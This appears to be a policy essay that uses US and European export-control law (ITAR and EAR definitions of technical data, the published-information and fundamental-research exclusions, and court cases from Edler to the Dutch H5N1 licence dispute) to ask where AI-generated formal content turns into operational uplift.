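# Abstract Formal Content and Operational Uplift: Where AI Policy Can Draw the Line

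## What the line is meant to separate

Export-control law restricts what people may send abroad without government permission. Most of it concerns objects such as missiles, machine tools and computer chips. Some of it concerns information, because a foreign factory with the right drawings can make a part instead of importing it. The United States has two sets of export-control regulations: the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), for military items, and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), for items with both civilian and military uses. Their drafters had to leave mathematics and general science unrestricted while still controlling documents that would let someone build a guidance system. In the 1990s, the US government treated encryption programs as items that needed an export licence, and academics and programmers who wanted to publish theirs sued.

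AI models raise a similar problem because they can produce a theorem, an algorithm or a formal model of some process on request. Most such output is as harmless as a textbook, but policymakers have to decide when it becomes practical help with a harmful act. Abstract formal content, at one end of the range, means theorems, equations, algorithms, models or other symbolic statements without the further information a particular task requires. Operational content, at the other end, means information specific and complete enough for its recipient to carry out a particular task.

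By December 2026 the problem has become real. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released on 6 October, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many optimization problems. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Anthropic models (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). The hypothesis had long been the central open problem about how prime numbers are distributed. Models have also found weaknesses in cryptography, and they work as agents that write, run and correct programs with little help from the user.

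### Five rungs from a theorem to a tool

The repeating-key cipher, a puzzle-book example, shows how far a piece of mathematics can be from practical use. Cryptanalysts broke it in the nineteenth century. The sender picks a keyword of, say, five letters. The first letter of the keyword sets how far to shift the first letter of the message along the alphabet, the second letter sets the next shift, and after five letters the keyword starts again.

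English uses its letters unevenly. If pᵢ is the frequency of the i-th letter of the alphabet, two letters picked at random from English text match with probability Σpᵢ², roughly 0.066. If all 26 letters were equally common, the probability would be 1/26, about 0.038. When the distance between two letters of the coded message is a multiple of the keyword's length, both have moved by the same shift, so they match exactly when the original letters matched, and the rate stays near 0.066. At any other distance the shifts are unrelated, and with a random keyword the expected rate falls to 0.038. This theorem concerns no particular message and contains no instructions.

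| Rung | What the recipient has | What work remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Theorem | The two matching rates, and the condition that separates them | Seeing that the rates reveal the keyword's length, and turning that into a method |
| 2. Algorithm | Steps: count matches at each distance, infer the length, then solve each group of letters as a simple shift | Settling the details (short messages, ties, punctuation) and writing the program |
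| 3. Source code | The program as people write and read it | Getting it to run, finding the errors, testing it |
| 4. Running program | A working solver on a machine | Obtaining a message, putting it in the right form, judging whether the answer makes sense |
| 5. Fitted program | A solver set up for the weekly puzzle page of one named newspaper: it fetches the page, picks out the cipher and prints the answer | Pressing start |

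The theorem is abstract formal content, and the fitted program is operational content for almost anybody. Whether content between these two is operational depends on the reader. The algorithm is enough for a programmer, but someone who has never written code can't use it without outside help.

The gaps between rungs also vary greatly from result to result. One theorem on Aaronson's October list shows that for every operation on n quantum bits, some helper function would let a quantum computer carry out the operation efficiently. The proof gives no efficient way to construct that function, so for practical purposes there is no second rung. Another result is an algorithm for multiplying large numbers in fewer than n log n steps, where n is the number of digits. Aaronson puts the new running time at roughly n times log n to the power 0.9999999999999. For numbers a million digits long, that saves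 less than one part in a trillion, before counting overhead.

A theorem can even suggest that an attack would be hard. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, lists a solved problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The problem is to find the grid point closest to a given point. Post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, relies on related problems. The theorem shows that even approximate answers are hard to compute in general. This doesn't help an attacker, but a filter that searched for discussion of lattices and ciphers would probably block it.

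The remaining work also includes understanding the result. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent years on the Unique Games Conjecture, and by Aaronson's account she still found OpenAI's proof unreadable without AI help. She had Astra gather the main claims about one component from across the paper. AI can also help with later steps, and a coding agent may turn a clear algorithm into a running program in an afternoon. The only steps that still take much effort are probably recognizing that a theorem yields a method and learning enough about one real system to fit a program to it.

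### Abstraction, notation and help

A text's level of abstraction, its notation, and how much it helps a given person do a given thing vary independently. People often conflate the three when they judge a text's danger by how it looks, treating prose as talk, equations as science and code as a tool.

Alpöge's proof, for example, is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Although it is written as code, its content is pure number theory, and running it only confirms that the proof holds. It would give a would-be codebreaker almost no help, even though much of today's encryption relies on prime numbers. Programmers could already run algorithms whose reliability depends on the hypothesis by assuming it was true, and the proof does not change the output of those programs. Aaronson also notes that an earlier AI result, a weaker form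 of the hypothesis, already implied most of the full hypothesis's consequences for number theory.

The sentence "the spare key is under the blue flowerpot" is plain prose with no technical content. It is useless to everyone except a person standing outside the right house, who needs no other help to get in.

A rule based only on notation would cover the Lean file but not the flowerpot. The EAR contain a similar rule. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* excludes a printed book of encryption source code but generally covers the same code on a disk.

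### Uplift and baseline

The property that matters for preventing harm is how much an output helps someone cause it. This help is usually called uplift, meaning the increase in an actor's chance of success, or the reduction in the time, cost or skill needed, that the output causes. Determining uplift requires a baseline, which is what the actor could have done without the output, using search, books, other models and any experts within reach.

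Suppose a puzzle fan with a library book has a 30% chance of solving a coded message in one evening, and a 90% chance with a model's help. The uplift is 60 percentage points. A cryptography student who would have succeeded 90% of the time without the model gets no uplift from the same text. If a free solver is already online, the puzzle fan's uplift also drops to almost nothing, because their chance of success without the model has risen.

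The choice of baseline can decide a dispute. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company understood the reason to be a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up only minor software flaws that were already known, that other public models could find them without any bypass, and that nothing disclosed to it gave "Mythos-specific uplift". This argument is sound if the baseline includes every other model on the market and the facts are right. But if five companies offer models with the same dangerous ability, each can truthfully report no uplift over the other four, even though a person who had none of them would gain a great deal from any one. Outsiders could not check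 the facts at the time because the government had published neither the order nor its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) pointed out three days later.

### How the ITAR and the EAR work

The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover articles on the US Munitions List, related services, and controlled information about the articles, called "technical data". Under the consolidated text in the Federal Register's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022), an exporter must first get the directorate's approval unless an exemption applies. Approval for a specific article or service takes the form of a licence. Officials may refuse or revoke a licence when they judge that world peace, national security or foreign policy calls for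 it. The regulations treat such decisions as not subject to review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the EAR, which reach much further. They cover ordinary commercial goods, software and "technology", the EAR's term for information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. With some exceptions, everything in the United States and everything of US origin is "subject to the EAR". BIS warns that this phrase does not mean a licence is required, which is the case only where another part of the regulations imposes that requirement.

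Under both regimes, a person can export information without shipping anything, for example by explaining a controlled drawing to a foreign visitor. The ITAR require a licence for "oral, visual or documentary disclosure" of technical data to foreign persons, whether in person, by telephone or online, according to *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles* in the eCFR, the government's continually updated edition of the rules. The EAR also count conversation, correspondence and visual inspection as ways of releasing technology.

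BIS's *Deemed exports* defines a deemed export as a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* explains to the university's researchers that no equipment has to leave the country. Naturalised citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. The EAR and the ITAR determine a foreign person's nationality differently. Suppose a foreign researcher in Ohio was born a Chinese citizen and later became a Canadian one. Under the EAR, a release to this researcher is an export to Canada, the most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under the ITAR, it is also an export to China, because the ITAR count every country in which the person has ever held either status.

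So the same words can be legal to share with one person and illegal to share with another. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* gives the example of a transfer that may need no licence if the recipient is a Canadian in Canada, may be a deemed export if the recipient is a South African in the United States, and may be illegal if the recipient is a Russian in Russia. The article also argues that both regimes define controlled information by its content, regardless of who or what produced it, which would treat a model's answer like an engineer's memo. The June order applied the logic of deemed exports to foreign nationals inside the country, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller 2026, *Trump administration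 lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

These rules do not always get stricter toward the top of the ladder. Under the EAR, showing controlled source code to a foreign colleague in the United States is a deemed export, but handing over the object code, the translated form that a machine runs, is not. Encryption software has special provisions. The rule restricts source code, on the third rung, but not object code, on the fourth, although the running program is easier to use. Presumably the drafters cared about what the colleague could learn, and someone who reads the source code can learn how the program works.

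The ITAR come closest to grading information by the work it leaves to the recipient. A "build-to-print" transfer gives a foreign manufacturer the engineering drawings for an article it can already produce, plus whatever else is strictly necessary to make it. A "build/design-to-specification" transfer gives only the requirements, to a firm that can both design and manufacture the article. When the Defense Department asks in writing for a quote or bid, exporters may send unclassified data of either kind without a licence to nationals of NATO countries, Australia, Japan and Sweden. This exemption excludes design methodology, engineering analysis and manufacturing know-how. Exporters may therefore use it to send a drawing of one part, but not an account of how engineers design such parts. The account is more general and leaves its reader more to do, but a reader who masters it can design parts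 that nobody has drawn yet.

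## General principles and information required for a controlled item

The ITAR can treat a drawing differently from the know-how behind it only because both already count as controlled information. An earlier test of specificity determines what counts, based on how closely a document relates to a particular item on the State Department's Munitions List or the Commerce Department's Commerce Control List. Disputes are about documents that fall between a lecture on aerodynamics, which concerns no particular item on either list, and the wing drawings of a fighter aircraft, which concern that fighter.

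### Technical data under the ITAR

Section 120.33 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Technical data* (2022), defines technical data in four parts, any one of which is enough.

Most engineering documents fall under the part on information "required for" a defense article, meaning an item on the Munitions List. This part covers information required for the article's design, development, production, manufacture, assembly, operation, repair, testing, maintenance or modification, so it includes repair manuals as well as blueprints. It does not cover information about an object that is not on the list, however dangerous the object is.

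Classified information counts if it merely relates to a defense article, a defense service or a "600-series" item, which is a military item on the Commerce Department's list. Information under an invention secrecy order, a government ban on an inventor disclosing an invention, counts whether or not it relates to a listed article. Software counts when it is "directly related" to a defense article.

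Under the same section, technical data do not include information about "general scientific, mathematical, or engineering principles commonly taught in schools, colleges, and universities". The section also excludes information in the public domain, certain telemetry, basic marketing information about what an article is for, and general descriptions of systems. A brochure may therefore explain that a radar tracks aircraft, but not how to build it.

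A document outside the exclusion is not automatically technical data. An obscure theorem in topology is not commonly taught, but it is not required for any defense article, so there is no need to consider the exclusion.

Other governments make a similar distinction. The *MTCR handbook*, which covers an international arrangement on missile technology, defines technology as "specific information which is required" to develop, produce or use a product, and excludes basic scientific research.

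### Edler, and how close is close enough

"Required for" and "directly related" can be read very broadly. In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had to decide how broadly. The fullest account of the facts here comes from the Justice Department's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981), an opinion by the office that advises the executive branch on law.

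Edler Industries, an American aerospace firm, agreed to give a French company technical assistance and data for a tape-wrapping program, and applied for export licences. The State Department refused them on policy grounds. Edler had begun to perform the contract while the applications were pending, and it continued after the refusal. A trial court convicted the firm and Vernon Edler. According to Judge Ely, who wrote the appeal opinion, the trial court fined the firm $25,000 and sentenced Vernon Edler to two years, suspended on condition that he serve ten weekends in a jail-type institution.

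On appeal the defendants argued that technical information was speech, and that the government could not make people get a licence before speaking. Lawyers call this a prior restraint, and American courts rarely allow it. The Ninth Circuit accepted the argument in part. It agreed that the government could control blueprints as well as weapons, since controlling weapons alone would achieve little. But it said a broad reading of the regulation threatened "serious interference with the interchange of scientific and technological information". Relying on the Constitution, the statute and its legislative history, the court held that the rules covered only technical data "significantly and directly related to specific articles on the Munitions List".

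On that reading, a prosecutor must identify a listed article and show that the data relate directly to it and are important to it. A treatise on composite materials would probably fail both tests, even if every missile designer used it.

For information with both peaceful and military applications, the Ninth Circuit also required the government to show that the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient intended the prohibited use. The court reasoned that, with this limit, the law controlled the conduct of helping foreign enterprises obtain military equipment and did not interfere with protected speech. The trial judge had read the law more broadly, so the Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial.

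The Justice Department thought the outcome was right but doubted that intention was the proper test. Its lawyers suggested that the danger comes from the technical capacity that the help creates. A foreign firm with no plan to make arms today may change its mind in five years, when the capacity is already abroad and out of reach. Yet the lawyers refused to extend *Edler* to everyone who might foresee a military use. They concluded that the government could not generally require a licence from a university lecturer, or from an engineer discussing theory at home with foreign friends, merely because a listener might take the information abroad and make weapons with it. In their view, Edler differed from the lecturer because it had agreed to help a particular foreign firm.

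Eleven years after *Edler*, the same court heard a defendant who relied directly on the exclusion for general principles. George Posey sold unclassified aircraft documents, most of which he got from the government through freedom-of-information requests. One charge concerned a design handbook for the C-130, a military transport plane. Posey said the handbook contained only general scientific, mathematical or engineering information, but two government experts testified that it was technical data. In one paragraph of *United States of America v. George Macarthur Posey, III*, Judge Norris (1989) held for the court that this testimony gave the jury enough to convict. A design handbook plausibly contains both kinds of material, and the opinion gives no method for separating them. When an exporter argues that information is general, the outcome may in practice depend on which expert the jury believes.

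Possible civilian uses are not a reliable defence either. *Sixth Circuit Dismisses Professor Roth's Appeal* (Burns, 2011) describes the case of J. Reece Roth, an emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee who was convicted partly for letting a foreign graduate student see technical data from an Air Force drone project. Roth argued on appeal that the ITAR did not cover the data because the next phase of the project would test the research on commercial aircraft, but the court ruled against him.

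### "Technology" and "required" under the EAR

The Commerce Department uses two definitions where the ITAR use one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) contains both definitions and explains the agency's reasons.

"Technology" is information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. It may take any form. The agency's examples include models, formulae and tables, so an equation can be technology. The item does not have to be on the list, so instructions for making a bicycle pump can be technology.

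The stricter controls depend on the word "required", which covers only the portion of the technology that is "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". Four commenters wanted BIS to use "required" in the definition of technology as well. BIS declined because not all technology under the regulations is on the Commerce Control List.

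BIS explains the phrase with an imaginary product X, which the list controls only if it runs at 400 MHz or more. A manufacturer using production techniques A, B and C can reach at most 399 MHz. With D and E added, the same manufacturer can reach 400. If f stands for the highest frequency a set of techniques allows, then

f(A, B, C) ≤ 399 and f(A, B, C, D, E) ≥ 400.

D and E are therefore "required" and A, B and C are not, even though nobody could build the product without them.

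BIS considered replacing this narrow test with a much wider one. Under its 2015 draft, any information used in developing, producing or using an item counted as peculiarly responsible unless one of four exceptions applied. One exception covered information identical to that already used in a product with few or no controls. Twelve commenters objected that the draft was confusing and dramatically expanded the controls. BIS agreed, dropped the draft, and instead revised the 400 MHz example to state explicitly that D and E are the peculiarly responsible techniques.

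The example does not settle the case where either D or E alone would be enough for the manufacturer to reach 400 MHz. Removing just one would change nothing, so it is hard to call either "peculiarly" responsible. The same problem arises for uplift when the baseline includes rival models.

Some list entries contain no numbers. One covers military aircraft "specially designed for a military use" that the State Department's list does not already name. The controlled characteristic is the military use, and any technology peculiar to it counts, "regardless of significance". In BIS's example, a company makes a civil aircraft switch and later modifies it to work in a military aircraft. Information common to both switches stays under the less strict civil entry. Only the additional or different information needed for the military version moves to the military entry, even if the change is trivial.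 *Edler*, by contrast, required a significant relation to the listed article.

Some entries control technology for the "use" of an item. BIS defines "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, and it requires all six. Information that covers only operation therefore does not meet such an entry, although some entries name single activities and control those.

The 2016 rule also tried to clarify where the ITAR begin to apply. They cover unclassified data that the Munitions List does not specifically name only if the data is directly linked to a defense article. The Munitions List uses the phrase "directly related" for this link, for example in the technical-data entry of Category I. BIS explained that it is not enough for the data to be usable with a defense article or to have something to do with its eventual functioning. If the Commerce list controls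 a component for a fighter, the information required to make that component stays under Commerce's control, even if the fighter can't fly without the component.

### A turntable under both regimes

A motorised turntable must turn to a chosen angle and stop there. In an invented example, the Commerce list controls commercial turntables that settle in 0.10 seconds or less, and the Munitions List names one model that points a military telescope.

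Let θ be the turntable's angle, r the angle the operator wants, and J its moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to spin up. The controller pushes in proportion to the remaining error and brakes in proportion to speed, with strengths Kp and Kd. Newton's second law gives

J θ″ + Kd θ′ + Kp θ = Kp r,

where each prime marks a rate of change. If the turntable overshoots slightly before settling, the swings shrink as e^(−Kd·t/2J), and it comes within about 2% of the target after roughly 8J/Kd seconds. With J = 0.01 and Kd = 0.5 in standard units, that is 0.16 seconds.

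On paper, anyone can meet the 0.10-second limit by doubling Kd, which reduces the time to 0.08 seconds. A real turntable may shake at that setting because its shaft twists and its motor lags. An engineer might stop the shaking with a filter tuned to the measured vibration of that particular shaft.

| What the engineer sends abroad | ITAR | EAR |
|---|---|---|
| The equation and the 8J/Kd rule | Not technical data: engineering courses commonly teach both | Not "required": slow turntables depend on them too |
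| The equation with figures for a 0.16-second commercial turntable | Not technical data: the telescope model does not need these figures | "Technology" if a maker needs the figures, but not "required" for a controlled turntable |
| A tuned design for one fast turntable, with filter settings and vibration measurements | Technical data if this is the telescope model | "Required" if this is a commercial model, at least for the filter that gets it under 0.10 seconds |

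The table assumes that nobody has published the figures or the design. An outsider could hardly tell the last two documents apart, since both are pages of equations with numbers filled in. Classifying them requires knowing which turntable the numbers describe and how fast it settles.

### A theorem that nobody has taught yet

Suppose a mathematician proves that a certain kind of filter will stop any flexible shaft from shaking, without measurements. The theorem contains no design figures and doesn't mention turntables. It is about as general as engineering mathematics can be, but it is only a week old, so nobody has taught it yet.

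"Commonly taught" is ambiguous here. A defence lawyer could say that the theorem concerns feedback and vibration, general principles that every engineering school teaches. A prosecutor could reply that schools teach those principles but not this theorem.

The drafting history suggests that the difficulty is real. In 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed adding the ITAR's words "general" and "commonly" to its own exclusion for teaching. Twenty-seven commenters said the change narrowed the exclusion and could bring courses with advanced or novel content under control. BIS agreed and went back to its older wording, which protects information released by instruction in a catalog course or its teaching laboratory. Under the EAR, then, the mathematician can present the theorem in a listed graduate course, but this exclusion does not cover a private email to a colleague abroad.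 The ITAR still use "general" and "commonly".

The 1980 draft revision of the ITAR handled new information better. As the Justice Department quotes it, the draft would have exempted information that nobody could reasonably expect to find "direct application" in making or repairing defense articles, with general mathematical information as an example. That wording would protect a new theorem with no foreseeable military use as soon as it appeared. But officials would have to predict what engineers will do with a piece of mathematics, and they would often get it wrong. Checking whether something is on a syllabus is much easier, though it is a weaker guide to danger.

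Even if the theorem falls outside the exclusion, it is technical data only if some defense article requires it. None does on the day of the proof. Two years later, a contractor may build a new telescope mount that works only because of the theorem. It would then be much easier to argue that the theorem, though unchanged, is "required for" a defense article.

The EAR can produce the same result. If the theorem is what gets commercial turntables under 0.10 seconds, it corresponds to technique D. Its generality does not exempt it, because BIS's definition expressly allows different products to share "required" technology. Most mathematicians publish, and publication usually removes a result from both regimes, so the problem mostly concerns results that someone keeps private.

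In discussing descriptions of systems, BIS called the possessor's willingness to share private information with competitors "a fairly reliable test" of whether technology falls under the regulations. This test works tolerably well for a turntable manufacturer but badly for a mathematician who is willing to share the information with everyone.

### The piece an expert lacks

"Peculiarly responsible" has the same logical structure as uplift, since both compare what is possible with the information and without it. BIS's baseline is the best product any manufacturer could make without controlled technology, while the baseline for uplift is what a particular person can already do.

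A foreign firm might have worked out techniques A, B, D and E by itself but not C. Because C is also widely used to make slower products, it is not "required" under the 400 MHz example. Yet an engineer who explains C to this firm gives it the only thing it lacks to make the controlled product. A beginner who receives D and E, the controlled techniques, can do nothing with them.

General methods are especially likely to be in the same position as C, because they are used for many products and so are rarely peculiar to the controlled one. A skilled team may have every measurement it needs and still lack the idea needed to interpret them.

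The drafters deliberately left out the recipient's skill. The 2015 draft referred to information "gleaned" by looking at equipment. A commenter objected that this word made the information's value depend on the viewer's ability, which is "unknowable and unquantifiable". The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed and changed the word to "revealed". An exporter can read a control list and test a product, but usually can't find out which techniques a customer has mastered.

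*Edler* makes the recipient partly relevant, because its rule applies to an exporter of dual-use information only if the exporter knows or has reason to know what the recipient intends. But the rule doesn't consider the recipient's skill. It would cover an engineer who explains C to a firm she knows is building the military version, provided C relates closely enough to a listed article, but not one who supplies the last missing piece to a brilliant team whose plans she has no reason to suspect.

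### Things that are not on the list

A control list can't name a device that nobody has invented, but it can cover many future devices because many of its entries describe a class. An entry for a product that "runs at 400 MHz or more" covers every faster version built later, and "specially designed for a military use" covers aircraft that haven't been designed yet. Lists miss new kinds of items whose danger depends on a property that no entry mentions.

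Officials can add an entry for a new item, which is the usual reply to this objection. The Arms Export Control Act, as reproduced by the research organisation TRAC, authorises the President to designate the defense articles that make up the Munitions List. But adding an entry answers the objection only if officials notice the new item in time. The 2016 definitions rule, which created no new kind of controlled item, took a year from proposal to final text and three more months to take effect. Officials can act faster in an emergency, but an amendment cannot recall information that has already left the country.

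The better argument for lists is that they let people find out in advance what the law forbids, which matters because exporting without a licence can be a crime. A rule against "information that substantially helps someone do harm" would fit the danger more closely than any list. But the turntable engineer would have to guess whether each conference talk was legal, and cautious people would stop giving talks.

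Lists do not always give exporters that notice, though, because an entry that describes a class leaves them to work out which items belong to it. *DDTC's Failure to Disclose Publicly That Particular Riflescope* (2009), a note from the law firm Crowell, describes a prosecution over a riflescope. The Munitions List covered scopes made to military specifications, but the State Department had not told the public that this model was one of them. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, accepted that naming every such scope might be a "fool's errand", but it reversed the conviction because prosecutors had not proved what the defendant knew about this scope.

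## Published information, open research and facts assembled from public sources

An exporter sometimes doesn't need to decide whether a list entry covers a document, because both the EAR and the ITAR leave most information uncontrolled once the public can obtain it, and both exclude much open academic research. These exclusions depend on whether the information is public or comes from open research, not on its content. A company may therefore need a licence to export an equation it keeps secret, even though a highly specific engineering drawing is usually uncontrolled once published.

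### "Published" under the EAR

Under section 734.7 of the EAR, unclassified technology or software is "published", and so outside the regulations, when someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination. Copyright does not count as a restriction. Published material includes patents, library holdings, talks at open gatherings and posts on public websites. The section makes exceptions for certain encryption software and for files that a machine can use to make firearms.

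Information can count as published before the public can read it. The section covers a manuscript, data set, algorithm or formula that its author sends to co-authors, editors or reviewers, at home or abroad, intending it to become public if a journal accepts it. Otherwise an author might need a licence whenever a journal chose a foreign referee.

When BIS revised the section in 2016, one commenter called internet posting a "loophole", because the website may be obscure and the post need not stay up for any minimum time. Another warned of "the risk of intentional abuse". BIS nevertheless confirmed that technology published this way is not subject to the EAR. If someone posts information that belongs to somebody else, BIS leaves the matter to other laws.

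Under this rule, the engineer with the fast turntable makes an illegal export if she emails the controlled filter design without a licence to one colleague in a country for which it needs one. Oddly, if she posts the design on a public website, where the same colleague and everyone else can read it, the EAR no longer covers it. Companies rarely do this because their competitors would get the design too, but an academic or an activist may want a result to spread.

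### The ITAR's narrower "public domain"

The ITAR's counterpart is "public domain", which section 120.34 defines as information that is published and generally accessible through listed channels, including bookshops, subscriptions, public libraries and patents. The term does not refer here to expired copyright. The list covers open conferences only if they take place in the United States, and it does not mention the internet. It includes fundamental research only at accredited American institutions of higher learning, whereas the EAR also cover such research at companies and government laboratories.

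The list also includes public release in any form after approval by the responsible government agency. An engineer who wants to post technical data online could reasonably conclude that she should get approval first. In 2015 the State Department proposed to state explicitly that information released without government authorisation would not be in the public domain. Thirty commenters sent objections to BIS, which replied that they concerned the ITAR, not its own rules. The State Department left the subject out of its 2016 revision and planned a separate proposal.

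The State Department's proposal would have closed the loophole. But it would also have required anyone who found a technical document on the internet to learn how it got there before sending it to a foreign colleague, whereas the EAR requires only that the document be public.

### Research that its authors are free to publish

The American rules on open research go back to National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan signed in September 1985. The directive, titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. It distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production.

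*Controls on Sensitive Research* quotes a passage saying that the products of federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control over this research, the mechanism is classification. This helps universities because classification is a formal decision by an official, which researchers can learn about before they start, instead of having to guess afterwards whether a result was too useful to share.

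*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reported that academics greeted the directive with relief, but that a careful reading revealed a loophole in its protection. The directive allows restrictions on unclassified research where "applicable U.S. Statutes" provide for them, and export controls are based on statutes. In 2016 a commenter told BIS that classification was the only permissible way to restrict government-funded research. BIS replied that this was incorrect and that unclassified results remain subject to the EAR if they don't meet its criteria for open research.

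The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* reproduces section 734.8 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under that section, technology or software is outside the EAR if it results from fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish it. Intending to publish here means being free to publish without restriction. A sponsor may still review a paper to protect a patent, if the delay is only temporary, or to remove secrets the sponsor supplied. Any controlled information the researchers receive for the work stays controlled.

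In 2016, BIS added mathematics to science and engineering as fields covered by the exclusion, at the suggestion of one of its advisory committees. It also restored software to the exclusion after 32 commenters objected to a draft that mentioned only technology. Some argued that research findings "may be written in natural-language or computer language". An openly developed algorithm can therefore qualify whether it is written in prose or in code.

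Information can come under the EAR or leave it without any change in its content. Suppose a mathematician working on a company's grant proves a theorem that makes controlled turntables possible. In March her contract lets her publish, so the theorem is outside the EAR. In June she agrees with the company to keep it secret, and it comes under the EAR. In December the company lifts the restriction, and the theorem is outside the EAR again. An engineer would have learned the same thing from it in June as in March.

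### Basic research as a matter of purpose

European rules exempt research based on its purpose, while the American test depends on whether the researchers can publish it. The EU's control list exempts "basic scientific research", as does the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which dozens of countries coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods. Britain kept the EU wording after leaving the EU. Charatsis's *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process* gives the definition as work undertaken principally to acquire new knowledge of fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective".

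| Unpublished research | American "fundamental research" | European "basic scientific research" |
|---|---|---|
| Pure theory, free to publish | Excluded from control | Excluded from control |
| Pure theory, kept secret by a sponsor | Not excluded | Excluded from control |
| Applied research, free to publish | Excluded from control | Not excluded |
| Applied research, kept secret by a sponsor | Not excluded | Not excluded |

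The European test would suit abstract formal content better if people could agree on a project's purpose. Charatsis traces the definition to the Frascati Manual, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's guide to collecting statistics on research spending. The manual also recognises "oriented" basic research, which is funded in the expectation that it will help with practical problems. Most grant applications promise such help. Charatsis cites an older set of 49 interviews with scientists and policymakers, in which one participant said that the private sequencing of the human genome would have been basic research if a university had done it for non-profit purposes.

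Guidance for universities sometimes uses technology readiness levels to make the test more concrete. These run from 1, where someone has observed a basic principle, to 9, where a finished system has been proven in use. A low level is fair evidence that researchers have no product, but it describes only the maturity of their own project, and a reader elsewhere may be much further along. The theorem about matching letters in a repeating-key cipher is at level 1 even if a reader has already written the rest of the program.

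### Roth's weekly reports

J. Reece Roth, the Tennessee professor in the drone case, told his university's export-control officer that the subject of his research was in the public domain. He had some reason to think so, because he had published on plasma technology and had written a paper with a former student, Daniel Sherman, on using plasma devices to influence a kind of flow that matters in flight. Sherman's company then won an Air Force contract to develop plasma actuators for controlling small military drones, and Roth worked on it as a consultant.

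The project's reports had a different status from the published work. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit in *USA v. John Roth, et al* (2011), Roth had signed a subcontract acknowledging export controls on the second phase, and the contract barred foreign nationals from working on it. Roth brought in a Chinese graduate student anyway. The student was supposed to work apart from the controlled data but eventually got the company's weekly reports. When Roth proposed an Iranian student as a successor, the export-control officer looked into the project, concluded that the data were controlled, and warned him not to take anything from the second phase to China.

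In May 2006 Roth went to China to lecture, carrying one weekly report on paper and others on a flash drive. Nobody opened the electronic files there. He also had the Chinese student send him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email address. A jury convicted him of fifteen counts of exporting defense articles and services without a licence, as well as conspiracy and wire fraud. He got four years in prison. The Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *University professor is Arms Control Act violator* calls his the first conviction for a deemed export.

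Roth did not appeal on the public-domain claim. Besides his argument about commercial test aircraft, he argued that the government had to prove he knew the items were on the Munitions List. The Sixth Circuit held that he only had to know his conduct was unlawful, which the warnings made easy to show. His case is strong evidence that new measurements in a public field of research are not all public. It is much weaker evidence about where the boundary lies, because Roth had accepted restrictions in writing and an expert had told him his work was controlled. A theorist with no such contract would be in a very different position.

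### A journal paper that needed an export licence

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that his team had produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. He submitted a paper to the journal Science, but the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended leaving out details that might help someone repeat the work. In March 2012 the board voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing a revised version.

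The Dutch government told parliament that sending detailed information about the virus outside the EU required an export licence, because the EU control list covered both the virus and technology for developing or producing it. An official rejected the basic-research exemption. Fouchier replied, "We simply will never apply for an export permit", according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. The maximum penalty for sending the paper without a licence was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000.

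An international group of experts met at a ministry in The Hague on 23 April to discuss the risks and benefits, the Dutch government (2012) reported to parliament. Fouchier applied for the licence under protest the next day. The minister granted it on 27 April, and Science published the paper in June. The medical center still wanted a court to rule that the government had no right to demand a licence.

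Its lawyer argued that the methods were already in the public domain because other scientists had published them, and that the team had only wanted to understand how the virus might spread. The district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments in September 2013. According to Enemark (2017) in *Influenza Virus Research and Eu Export Regulations*, the judges read the exemptions narrowly because the regulation's priority was to stop the spread of weapons. They found that the team had gone beyond known methods and that producing an airborne virus was a practical goal. They also held that researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic research, as CIDRAP News reported at the time in *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*.

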